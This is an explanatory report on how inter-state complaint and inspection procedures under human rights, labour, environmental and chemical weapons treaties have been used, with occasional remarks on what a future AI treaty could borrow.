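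In CERD's *Report of the ad hoc conciliation commission* (2024), the commission's five members still concluded that settlement building, house demolitions, checkpoints and unequal access to land, roads and building permits amounted to racial segregation. On apartheid, they recalled CERD's earlier calls for Israel to eradicate such policies. They asked Israel to end all settlement activity and Palestine to condemn violence by Hamas and other armed groups.

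The commission could not investigate on the ground, so it based these findings on written material from UN bodies, campaign groups and academics. It acknowledged that it could not apply the standard of proof usual in UN investigations. Israel rejected the result as "absurd and distorted" in its written response, *CERD Ad hoc “Conciliation Commission” Report* (2024).

Tamada (2021), in *Inter-State Communication under ICERD*, had doubted that this kind of procedure could serve as collective enforcement. Conciliation helps two states reach a solution both accept, and the convention, unlike its European counterpart, does not mention collective enforcement. The case at least partly supports this doubt. Because one side was absent, the commission could not conciliate. The procedure became an investigation instead, and took six years and four months from complaint to published report.

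The report may matter more for what other governments do with it. On 24 December 2025 CERD called on all parties to ensure that their cooperation and money did not support discriminatory policies in the occupied territory. It also urged appropriate sanctions against individuals and groups that incite segregation or racial violence, according to the committee's press release, reprinted in Scoop's *State Of Palestine V Israel* (2025). CERD cannot compel any of this. It appears to have received no fourth complaint since 2018.

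### The European Convention on Human Rights

Article 33 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets any party bring any alleged breach by another to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. The complaining state does not have to show harm to itself or its citizens. In *Austria v. Italy* (1961), the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints until 1998, explained that a state using the procedure was alleging a violation of the "public order of Europe" rather than enforcing its own rights.

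Pervou (2025), in *The ECtHR as a state dispute Court*, explains that the European Court of Human Rights will examine a state's complaint without first asking for evidence that there is a case to answer, as long as the allegation is genuine. Defenders of this leniency usually argue that governments don't accuse one another lightly, so their complaints deserve attention.

Governments have been reluctant to bring such complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights' *Q & A on Inter-State Cases* (2025) puts the total at just over 30 since the convention took effect in 1953, with 16 still pending in July 2025. Individuals and companies bring almost all of the Court's cases. But states have been filing more often. Of the 28 cases Judge Tim Eicke counted in October 2021, 16 dated from 2007 or later and seven from the previous two years.

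The case closest to the procedure's original purpose began after army officers seized power in Greece on 21 April 1967, suspended basic rights and arrested thousands of opponents. That September, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the Commission, and they later added allegations of torture. The four states had no dispute of their own with Greece, and the victims were Greeks.

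The officers argued that the threat of a communist takeover had forced them to suspend rights, which the convention allows in a public emergency. Members of the Commission heard witnesses and travelled to Greece in 1969, where the government kept them away from some prisons and detainees. In its report that November, the Commission found that there had been no such emergency and that the security police had tortured political prisoners as a regular practice.

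Greece had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so the final decision was left to the governments of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention. On 12 December 1969, facing an imminent vote on its suspension, Greece announced that it was leaving the organisation and renounced the convention. The other governments endorsed the Commission's findings in April 1970. The four complainants brought a second case that month, about a political trial, but Greece's departure took effect soon afterwards.

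The complaint did not bring down the regime, which fell in July 1974 after backing a disastrous coup in Cyprus. Greece rejoined the Council of Europe that November. But by the time the regime fell, the officers had lost their standing among European governments, and the Commission had documented the torture while it was still happening. The case also helped to establish that victims need not exhaust local courts when the abuse is official practice, and Palestine made the same argument half a century later. The case gave some impetus to the UN's work on a ban on torture as well.

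Governments without a stake of their own have tried this only once more. In 1982 Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden complained about Turkey's military government. In the 1985 settlement, Turkey agreed to report on its efforts to prevent torture and held out the prospect of ending martial law within 18 months. Many human rights lawyers thought the five governments had settled for too little.

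Most other cases have come out of wars, occupations or disputes over a state's own people. The European Court of Human Rights' *Inter-State applications*, which lists cases by complainant and accused, shows the same pairs repeatedly: Cyprus and Turkey, Georgia and Russia, Ukraine and Russia, Armenia and Azerbaijan. According to the Armenian news site pan.am, 12 of the 15 cases under examination when the Court published its 2025 annual report concerned conflicts.

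The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the largest of these cases, *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, on 9 July 2025. The case combined complaints about the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014, the full-scale invasion of 2022 and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which killed 298 people, 196 of them Dutch. The Court found Russia responsible for destroying the aircraft and for a long pattern of unlawful killing, torture, forced labour and the transfer of Ukrainian children to Russia.

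In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had to answer for its attacks in Ukraine, including those during active hostilities. This changed the position the Court had taken in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), when it declined to judge what Russian forces did during the five days of active fighting in August 2008 because neither side controlled the area in the chaos of battle. Under that earlier ruling, an army could escape review for as long as it kept fighting.

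The ruling had much less effect on Russia's behaviour. Russia had stopped being a party to the convention on 16 September 2022, after the Council of Europe expelled it over the invasion. The Court could still judge what had happened before that date, but the Kremlin called the ruling null and void. The judges postponed their decision on compensation.

The case also shows how a government with no direct stake can take part at lower risk. Twenty-six other states intervened in support of Ukraine's legal position, though most of them would probably never have started a case themselves. *Inter-state communications before UN treaty bodies*, a post from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, describes such interventions in cases about Ukraine as massive.

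Complaints by states have also outlasted those by individuals. In September 2026 the Court dropped most of the remaining individual cases about abuses inside Russia, because it thought it had dealt with the issues sufficiently and could not justify the cost of continuing. It kept the cases between states and those about conflicts, according to *ECHR drops remaining individual human-rights complaints against Russia*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

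A state can win its case and not be paid. In 2014 the Court ordered Turkey to pay Cyprus €90 million, for the relatives of 1,456 missing people and for Greek Cypriots living in an enclave in the north. Years later Turkey had still not paid. The procedure has worked better in small disputes between states on good terms. Denmark complained in 1997 that Turkish police had ill-treated a Danish citizen, and in 2000 Turkey paid compensation, expressed regret and accepted Danish help with police training.

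Pervou worries that complaints over wars are pushing out what she calls "altruistic" ones, and could turn a human rights court into a general tribunal for disputes between European states. She points out that other governments have stayed silent about systematic abuses such as forced disappearances and the violent return of asylum seekers at borders. States use the other regional systems even less. BIICL counts three state complaints in Africa, all to the African human rights commission.

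### The International Labour Organization

The ILO has the oldest of these procedures, which has been in its constitution since 1919. Every member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual International Labour Conference. The employers' and workers' delegates vote independently of their government and can file a complaint against any government, including their own.

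Under Article 24, an association of workers or employers can report that a country is not keeping a labour convention it has ratified. The ILO's executive board, the Governing Body, can ask the government for a reply and publish the exchange if it finds the reply unsatisfactory. Article 26 provides for a more serious complaint, which a government may bring against any other if both have ratified the convention, even if the complaining government has not been harmed. Any delegate to the Conference may also complain, and the Governing Body can act on its own initiative.

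The Governing Body then decides whether to appoint a commission of inquiry, normally three independent experts who hear witnesses and recommend changes. The accused government has three months to accept the recommendations or refer the case to the ICJ. If it does not carry out the recommendations in time, Article 33 lets the Governing Body recommend to the Conference whatever action it considers "wise and expedient" to secure compliance.

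The ILO had appointed fourteen commissions of inquiry by 2023. Governments started only two of the cases, both in 1961. Ghana accused Portugal of forced labour in its African colonies, and a few months later Portugal accused Liberia of forced labour at home. Ghana had suffered no particular injury, though it was campaigning against colonial rule. Portugal's complaint looked like retaliation, since Liberia had just pressed the UN Security Council to discuss Angola. Delegates, a trade union body or the Governing Body itself started the other twelve cases.

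Myanmar became the main test of Article 33. In June 1996, 25 workers' delegates complained that its military government was forcing civilians to carry supplies for the army and build roads. The government refused to admit the commission of inquiry, which interviewed refugees in neighbouring countries instead. In 1998 the commission found that forced labour was widespread and systematic.

In June 2000 the Conference used Article 33 for the first time. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure that these dealings did not support forced labour. The measures took effect that November. Myanmar then made concessions slowly, accepting an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a system for receiving victims' complaints in 2007. In 2012 it replaced the laws that permitted forced labour, and in 2013 the Conference lifted its last restrictions.

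The pressure probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Western sanctions and the generals' own decision to open up the country after 2010, on which the progress also depended. The army seized power again in February 2021, and a new commission of inquiry reported in 2023 that the authorities were using forced labour and persecuting trade unionists. The Conference applied Article 33 to Myanmar a second time in June 2025. There is little sign that the measures have changed the policy of President Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup.

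In Belarus, the ILO moved more slowly and achieved less. Workers' delegates complained in 2003 that the government was suppressing independent unions, and a commission of inquiry agreed the next year. The European Union withdrew trade preferences from Belarus in 2007 because the government had not carried out the recommendations. The Conference did not use Article 33 until June 2023. By then the courts had dissolved the independent unions and imprisoned several of their leaders. The government did not restore the unions in response to the Conference's action.

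A complaint can achieve more before it reaches that stage. In 2014 workers' delegates accused Qatar of forced labour among migrants preparing for the football World Cup. The Governing Body repeatedly put off appointing a commission while it pressed for reforms, and closed the case in 2017 when Qatar agreed to a reform programme with the ILO. Over the next few years Qatar dropped most of the rules that had stopped migrants from changing jobs or leaving the country. Unlike Belarus and Myanmar's generals, Qatar had a reputation to protect before the tournament.

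Because delegates can complain themselves, a case can start with less strain on diplomatic relations. A Norwegian union official who accuses Belarus doesn't commit Norway's government to anything. If an AI treaty gave a similar right to engineers' associations or AI companies, they could start a case even when every government preferred to keep quiet. But companies might also use the right against their competitors.

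### How many complainants had no stake of their own?

Very few complaints were altruistic, and the exact number depends on the definition. Pervou also counts Ireland's 1971 complaint about British interrogation methods in Northern Ireland, because it challenged systematic abuse. A stricter test would exclude the complaint, since Ireland had a long-standing claim to the territory and close ties to the victims. The table uses the stricter test.

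| Procedure | Who may complain | Who decides | Use | Complaints by states with no stake of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN racial discrimination convention | Any party | CERD, then a conciliation commission that can only recommend | 3 complaints, all in 2018 | None |
| European Convention, Article 33 | Any party | A court with binding judgments | Just over 30 cases since 1953 | 3 cases: Greece twice, Turkey once |
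| ILO constitution, Article 26 | A government that has ratified the same convention, a Conference delegate or the Governing Body | A commission of inquiry, with the ICJ available afterwards | 14 commissions by 2023, 2 of them started by governments | 1 at most: Ghana against Portugal |

A state with a stake in a complaint can still be right. The European Court of Human Rights upheld most of Ukraine's allegations, and a state directly affected by an abuse usually has the best evidence of it. But a procedure that depends on such states will miss abuses that harm no other government, and those abuses were the main reason for giving every party the right to complain.

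Groups of four or five governments brought all three European complaints by outsiders, sharing the political risk. All three were against military regimes in countries that belonged to the Council of Europe and wanted, at least at first, to stay in it. No group of governments has brought such a case in Strasbourg since 1982. More recent outsiders, such as The Gambia against Myanmar and Canada and the Netherlands against Syria, have gone to the ICJ instead. The Genocide Convention has no expert committee that could have heard a complaint, and Syria had not accepted state complaints to the torture committee.

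## How have they fared under environmental treaties?

Environmental treaties often deal with dangers that cross borders, and many let any party bring another before a compliance committee. Governments have almost never done so. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees*, a 2024 chapter by the lawyers Bendel and Suedi, counts twelve such complaints before three committees. Nine came under the Espoo Convention on cross-border environmental assessment, two under the Aarhus Convention on the public's environmental rights, and one under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The Espoo committee numbers these complaints in order and had still listed only nine in the *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023), published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

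In eleven of the twelve cases, a state complained about its neighbour. The Kyoto complaint is the exception.

### Helping or accusing

Lawyers distinguish two ways of dealing with a state that does not comply with a treaty. In an adversarial procedure, one state accuses another and a third party decides who is right. In a facilitative procedure, a committee works with the non-complying state and offers advice, money, technology or help with its reports. The case for the facilitative approach is that governments often break environmental treaties because they lack the staff, data or funds to comply, and an accusation does not provide them. Governments also find the facilitative approach easier to accept.

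Negotiators designed most environmental committees to be facilitative and added complaints between states as a concession to governments that wanted something tougher. Some governments resisted even that. In talks on the Basel Convention, which covers trade in hazardous waste, Australia argued that letting parties raise each other's performance did not suit a consultative procedure. The parties settled on a narrow version that requires the complaining state to have a specific relationship with the accused one.

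Bendel and Suedi point out that many committees exclude the complaining state after it complains and discuss the problem privately with the accused state. This may encourage the accused government to admit its difficulties, but the complaining state cannot challenge that government's account. The Espoo committee is more even-handed, at least formally, since it asks both governments for written comments.

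### Why the Espoo cases are between neighbours

The 1991 Espoo Convention applies to large projects that could do significant harm across a border. Before approving such a project, a government must notify the states it might affect, assess the likely damage there and consult them. Each party owes this duty to all the others, but the duty is meant to protect neighbouring states. If Doria planned a dam upstream of Calder and told nobody, Calder would have good reason to complain, but Arden, an ocean away, would have lost nothing. The nine complaints concern projects such as nuclear plants, mines, hydropower dams and changes to rivers.

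The oldest case concerned a shipping canal that Ukraine was building through its part of the Danube Delta, a wetland it shares with Romania. In 2004 Romania complained to the Aarhus committee that Ukraine had kept local and international campaign groups out of the planning. The committee found against Ukraine in February 2005. Romania also complained under the Espoo Convention about the canal's effects across the border, and UNECE's record of the parties' 2008 meeting includes a decision on that complaint.

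Fifteen years later, in September 2023, the Espoo committee concluded that Ukraine was still in breach, even after making allowance for the war. Ukraine had made some progress. It had signed an agreement with Romania in November 2022, and in May 2023 it sent Romania its environmental assessment of a new project to rebuild the canal. Romania then consulted its own public on it, so 19 years after its first complaint it was getting the sort of consultation it had wanted.

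Montenegro has used the procedure twice. In 2019 it complained that Albania was building a small hydropower plant on the Cijevna, a river they share, without considering the effects downstream. According to Serbia Energy, a trade news site, Montenegro had already asked for information, and Albania had replied that it had no need to consult because its plants would not affect the river's flow in Montenegro. Albania was in effect judging for itself whether the duty to consult applied.

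The two governments made progress on the same river through a gentler procedure under a different UN treaty, on shared waters. Montenegro asked that treaty's committee for advice instead of accusing Albania of a breach, and Albania agreed to take part. They then agreed to set up a joint technical group to monitor the river and exchange information, according to Environment SEE's *Albania and Montenegro transboundary Cijevna/Cem River preservation*. This is good evidence for the facilitative approach, though the procedure needed Albania's consent.

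Montenegro's other complaint was against Bosnia and Herzegovina, over the planned Buk Bijela dam on the Drina. The complaint evidently did not stop the two countries from talking. Their officials met to discuss the dam while the case was pending, according to a record kept by the Energy Community, an organisation that links the European Union's energy market with its neighbours'.

The ninth complaint was much more hostile. In April 2023 Belarus accused Poland of damaging the Białowieża Forest, a World Heritage Site that spans their border, by building a barrier through it. Poland had built the barrier to stop migrants it said Belarus was sending across. Poland argued that the convention did not cover border walls and that, even if it did, Article 2(8) let national laws on security take precedence. Belarus rejected the security argument. The committee asked Poland to explain its security reasons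 in detail, and asked both governments how they defined "deforestation" and a "large area".

The committee later issued findings on Poland's compliance. The European Union and its members gave Poland's border defences their full support and insisted that Article 2(8) covers such projects, in statements reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026). Belarus was still protesting in late November 2026.

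Despite Belarus's obvious political motive, its complaint could be correct, and the committee took it seriously. The case also shows how important a security exception can be. Governments would probably want a similar clause in an AI treaty, and it could cover almost any advanced AI project, so the drafters would have to say who decides whether a claim of national security is genuine.

### Lithuania and the Belarusian nuclear plant

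Belarus built its first nuclear power station at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. Lithuania complained under both conventions. In its Aarhus complaint of March 2015, it alleged that Belarus had denied people detailed information about the plant while planning and building it.

In findings published in 2021, the Aarhus committee concluded that Belarus had "failed to comply" with several provisions, and recommended changes to the country's laws and administrative practice. The first reactor had been supplying electricity since November 2020. A right to take part in decisions about a plant is much less useful once the plant is running, and the committee had no power to halt construction while it considered the case.

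Belarus left the Aarhus Convention in 2022, after the other parties voted to suspend some of its rights because it had closed down Ecohome, an environmental group that had campaigned against the plant. Lithuania's complaint was not the immediate cause, but Belarus, like Greece in 1969, found it easier to leave than to comply.

The Espoo case about the plant has outlasted the Aarhus one. In 2023 both governments were still sending the committee annual reports on it and commenting on each other's.

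### Findings that other governments must adopt

The parties normally endorse a committee's findings, but in two recent disputes a wealthy democracy has tried to stop them.

Before the Aarhus parties met in November 2025, Britain said it would not endorse a finding that it had failed to consult the public routinely on draft environmental laws. On the morning of the meeting, it also rejected a finding about the high cost of going to court over the environment. As Day recounts in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*, Britain first proposed postponing endorsement of the findings against every party until the next meeting, four years later, but the proposal failed.

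The second dispute concerns Tricastin-1, a French nuclear reactor that started up in 1980 and was meant to run for 40 years. In 2023 France's nuclear regulator extended this to 50, and France did not assess the risks for neighbouring countries. The Espoo committee drafted a finding that this broke the convention. France asked the other parties to reject the draft finding at their meeting in Geneva on 1–4 December 2026, according to the German newspaper taz's *Französisches AKW Tricastin-1*.

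The Tricastin case began with a complaint by Greenpeace, not by a neighbouring government, according to a press release from three campaign groups reprinted in nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026). A campaign group cannot formally start an Espoo case, but it can send the committee information, and the committee may open a case itself if that information creates a "profound suspicion" of a breach. Several of France's neighbours have old reactors of their own, or other good reasons not to quarrel with France, whereas Greenpeace could accuse France with little risk to itself.

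### South Africa's complaint under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed industrialised countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Its compliance committee had an enforcement branch, which could impose penalties, and a facilitative branch, which gave advice. Any party could raise another party's conduct with the committee without showing that it had itself suffered harm.

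In 2006 South Africa complained to the facilitative branch on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that it was then chairing. Several industrialised countries had not submitted their progress reports six months after the deadline. The late reports did no particular harm to South Africa or anyone else, but the developing countries had a political interest. They had accepted no emission limits themselves and wanted to check that richer countries were keeping to theirs. Even so, this is the closest any government has come to using an environmental committee for the common good.

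The complaint failed on procedure. South Africa had identified the accused countries only as those whose reports were six months late, and the complaint went to the fifteen that fitted the description. The branch's rules did not make clear whether one party could complain for a group, or against several countries at once. The branch also objected that South Africa had not supplied supporting information or tied the late reports to specific commitments. It closed the cases against Latvia and Slovenia because they had submitted their reports in the meantime. The other thirteen cases ended without a ruling on whether those countries had broken the protocol.

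Bendel and Suedi think the branch was too strict, since everybody knew which countries South Africa meant. They suspect its members lacked confidence in their own authority because they had never handled such a complaint. That seems plausible. When states seldom use a procedure, its first serious case will come before people with no practice, who may prefer to dismiss it on a technicality.

The facts were easy to establish, since anyone could check whether a report had arrived. A complaint may be unnecessary for this kind of breach. The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC, 2018) quotes the protocol's guidelines on the regular reports known as national communications. If one is more than six weeks late, the committee and the parties are notified automatically and the delay becomes public. In August 2018 the secretariat listed Belarus, Turkey and Ukraine as late, and no government had to accuse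 them. An AI treaty that required regular reports on large training runs could copy this rule.

### Why the Paris Agreement has no such complaint

The Paris Agreement of 2015, which covers nearly every country, has a compliance committee but does not let one party complain to it about another. Bendel and Suedi interviewed three of the negotiators to find out why. Some governments had rejected the idea at once. One negotiator called it "impossible to include", and another recalled that governments were very reluctant to have anyone point a finger at them.

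Governments also feared that a country might use a complaint about climate policy to pursue an unrelated quarrel, or that the accused country might retaliate by searching for breaches by its accuser. A note from the talks in May 2017 warned that letting others refer cases could make the committee "politicized, adversarial, intrusive and redundant". A committee can dismiss abusive complaints, but this did not reassure governments when so much was at stake.

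The supporters of a committee had trouble getting one. One of them told reluctant colleagues that journalists and students at home would ask what happened when a state did not comply, and that the colleagues would struggle to answer without a committee. At first, many governments would accept only states reporting their own non-compliance. They later agreed that the committee could also open cases itself, but many still rejected complaints by campaign groups. If the supporters had insisted on letting states complain about each other, they might have ended up with no committee.

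According to C2ES, an American climate policy institute, the committee can now open a case itself when a state fails to submit a required document, such as its national climate plan, or to take part in a required review. It can also look at significant and persistent inconsistencies in a state's information and at problems that affect many states, but it cannot impose penalties.

This works well for finding missing documents. In July 2026 the committee reported that 45 countries had not submitted a new climate plan 18 months after the deadline, according to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). Twelve of them had ignored its repeated attempts to find out why, and the committee could do little more than invite them to its next meeting. It also cannot rule that a plan is too weak. A party that wants to use the International Court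 of Justice's climate opinion to get such a ruling must find a court with jurisdiction.

### The ozone treaty and the return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and many people regard it as the most successful environmental treaty. Any party may raise another party's conduct with the protocol's committee without showing harm, yet the protocol is not among the three treaties in Bendel and Suedi's count. Its cases have come from states that reported themselves and from the secretariat, which compares each country's annual figures with its limits.

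In 1995, for example, Russia and four other former Soviet bloc countries announced that they would miss the deadline for phasing out the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties arranged financial help for Russia and restricted its exports of those chemicals while it caught up. The procedure was facilitative, but the parties could offer money and restrict trade to encourage compliance.

But national figures can miss illegal production, as they did with CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. All parties were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. In 2018 a team led by scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that worldwide emissions had been rising since about 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so somebody was probably making more.

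Measurements of CFC-11 in the air over remote places showed that emissions had risen, but not where. To find the source, scientists used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which recorded sharp peaks of the gas when the wind blew from certain directions. They combined these readings with computer models of the weather to estimate how much each upwind region had released. In 2019 they traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They couldn't locate the rest, because much of the world has no station close enough.

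Meanwhile, in 2018, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and reporters from *The New York Times* found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned gas. China's government disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and promised better monitoring. Later measurements showed that by 2019 global emissions and those from eastern China had fallen to roughly their levels before the increase.

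No government is known to have lodged a formal complaint against China. Instead, the parties discussed the emissions at their regular meetings and asked their scientific advisers to investigate. A complaint might have produced a formal finding and a deadline, but it might also have led China to defend its factories instead of inspecting them. China had good reasons to cooperate because the production was illegal under Chinese law and China had accepted international money to end it. A government secretly running the banned project itself would have had much less reason to cooperate.

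## How have they fared under the chemical and biological weapons treaties?

Governments that make chemical or biological weapons usually do so in secret and deny it when asked. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had this in mind when they let any party demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory. None of the 193 parties has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments have pursued their accusations against Syria and Russia by other means. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, and both formal complaints under it ended without a finding.

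### What a challenge inspection would involve

Under Article IX of the CWC, parties "should" try to clear up doubts between themselves before asking for an inspection, but they don't have to. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, summarised a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries discussed an imaginary case. They thought many governments would take offence at an inspection request made without private talks first. But such talks also warn a guilty government, which can then remove the evidence.

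The accuser can choose any site, including one the accused state has never declared. The treaty sets no standard of proof for the information the accuser must hand over. Stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members. As Tucker points out, a member who is absent or barred from voting in effect supports the inspection.

The accuser also draws a boundary around the site, and the host may propose a wider one. The limits in the table come from the treaty's verification annex, reproduced in *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

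| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state learns which site the inspectors want to see | At least 12 hours before they reach its border |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| The host accepts the boundary or proposes another | 24 hours after they arrive |
| The host brings the team to the boundary | 36 hours after they arrive |
| The two sides agree on the boundary | 72 hours after the team reaches the site, or the host's version stands |
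| The inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they arrive in the country |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

A host country that used all the time it was allowed could keep inspectors outside the site for four and a half days. Even then, they would normally finish about eight days after landing. By comparison, the racial discrimination committee's case about Israel took more than six years.

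While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits, check departing trucks and take samples of air and soil just outside the boundary. They cannot search people or private cars on the way out. The experts at Tucker's workshop noted that staff could drive away with incriminating documents. Removing a nerve gas production line would be much harder and would probably leave traces. An AI developer could find it easier to cheat, since a copy of a model fits on a few portable drives.

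Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access", negotiating with the host over what they may see. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. It can also have the inspectors pick a sample of buildings instead of visiting them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. The host may take these steps to protect national security, but it may not use that as a pretext to conceal a violation.

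Several countries have rehearsed such inspections at home. After four years of trials at British government sites, a Foreign Office official told the workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. This is encouraging for any treaty that would send inspectors into secret facilities, although the British hosts had no violation to conceal. The trials also showed how easily participants could become angry with each other. In one, the person playing the accuser's observer had orders to collect intelligence. The hosts shut the observer in a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up.

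The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, still trains inspectors in case a member requests a challenge inspection. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) suggests that the members are less prepared. In May 2025, 51 of them had not named the airports or border posts where a team could enter, and 107 had not provided any information about the radio frequencies it could use, although the treaty requires both.

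### Why nobody has asked for one

The most common explanation is fear that an inspection would fail. An accused government might refuse to let the inspectors in, or might remove the evidence first. The experts at the 2002 workshop thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled shells, and more likely to find a pattern of inconsistencies. A guilty state could present such a result as proof of innocence. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that governments worried a botched first inspection could discredit the procedure itself.

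Governments also want to protect their intelligence. They can keep a request vague, but inspectors who have 84 hours to search a large chemical plant need to know which building to look in. Whatever a government tells the Council goes to the other members' capitals and will probably leak. The workshop advised governments to rely on press reports and other public material as far as possible, and to give the inspectors further details in confidence.

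A third worry is retaliation. In *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, a memo for an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, Stricker (2026) writes that states fear requesting an inspection would bring inspectors to their own sites in return. She also reports that Israel has never ratified the convention, partly because another party could demand an inspection of its nuclear facilities.

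The United States has never requested an inspection in Iran, although it was already accusing Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention when Tucker's experts met in 2002 and has reported since 2011 that it cannot certify Iran's compliance. In June 2025 Israel bombed a research complex where it said Iran was developing weapons from anaesthetics. Israel had no right to request an inspection there because it had not ratified the convention, but its allies could have requested one.

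A more hopeful explanation is that nobody has needed the procedure because it has deterred violations. It may have discouraged some governments, though nobody can count the weapons programmes that never began. But it did not deter Syria, which kept chemical weapons for years after joining the treaty and used them repeatedly. The procedure also becomes a weaker deterrent the longer it goes unused, as some officials and analysts were already warning in 2002.

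In September 2013 the Executive Council told the OPCW to inspect any Syrian site that a party named, unless the Director-General thought the inspection unwarranted or the parties resolved the matter by talking. The Council could not vote to stop such an inspection. According to Trapp, no party used this stronger procedure either. Easier rules would therefore probably not have been enough to get parties to request inspections. In the Syrian case, at least, fear of failure and of the political consequences deterred them more than any defect in the rules did.

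### What governments did about Syria

In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes. Under a US-Russian deal, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations removed or destroyed.

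By 2014 there were new reports of attacks, mostly with chlorine. The Director-General set up a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government's consent, and a second team to look for gaps in what Syria had declared. Relying on consent got inspectors into the country, but it also meant that the parties had never negotiated the mission's rules, so Syria and Russia could dispute its methods and standard of proof whenever they disliked its conclusions. The mission also had no mandate to say who was responsible for the attacks (International Peace Institute, 2017).

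The UN Security Council filled that gap in 2015 with a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, used its veto to end the investigation.

The next large attack came on 7 April 2018 in Douma, near Damascus. It killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. Greengarden argues for a challenge inspection instead. In theory, it could have brought inspectors to the site within days and given them a clear legal right to be there. But they would still have depended on the Syrian army and its Russian allies to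 let them through a war zone, as the fact-finding mission did.

Britain then called a special conference of all the parties, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and some other states argued that this rewrote the convention without following the amendment procedure. In April 2020 the team set up to do this work blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria ignored the deadline.

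On 21 April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. They had never imposed this penalty before. The attacks that led to it had begun seven years earlier. Stricker argues the suspension was still useful, because it limited Syria's ability to disrupt meetings and gave it something to regain.

It did not make President Bashar al-Assad disclose his weapons. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Assad had declared 26 sites, but in January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at undeclared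 sites. The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July, as the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports.

The investigators were therefore right about Syria, and most parties were willing to act on their findings. But for a decade neither the findings nor the penalty got the hidden weapons out of the country. During that time, any party could have named some of the suspected sites for inspection. Inspectors might have found weapons there, or Syria might have refused them entry, which would at least have made its guilt harder to deny.

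### Written questions to Russia

In March 2018 someone smeared a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists, on a door handle in Salisbury, England. The target was Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died. Britain blamed Russia and demanded an explanation, but not through the Article IX procedure. It also asked the OPCW to identify the poison. According to Trapp, British officials hinted that Russia had an undeclared weapons programme but never formally raised this at the OPCW as a breach.

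Governments came closest to a formal Article IX case after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. He fell ill on a flight in Siberia in August 2020 and was taken to Germany for treatment. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a Novichok-type agent in his samples. In October 2021, 45 countries put written questions to Russia under Article IX, which gave it ten days to answer. Russia denied involvement and sent questions of its own to Western governments. The 45 countries said Russia had not answered their questions, but they did not request an inspection.

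It is hard to see which site they would have named, since the poisoning had taken place more than a year earlier and a small laboratory can make a few grams of nerve agent. Stricker suspects that governments also hesitated because Russia would almost certainly have refused access, which would have shown the world how little the OPCW could do.

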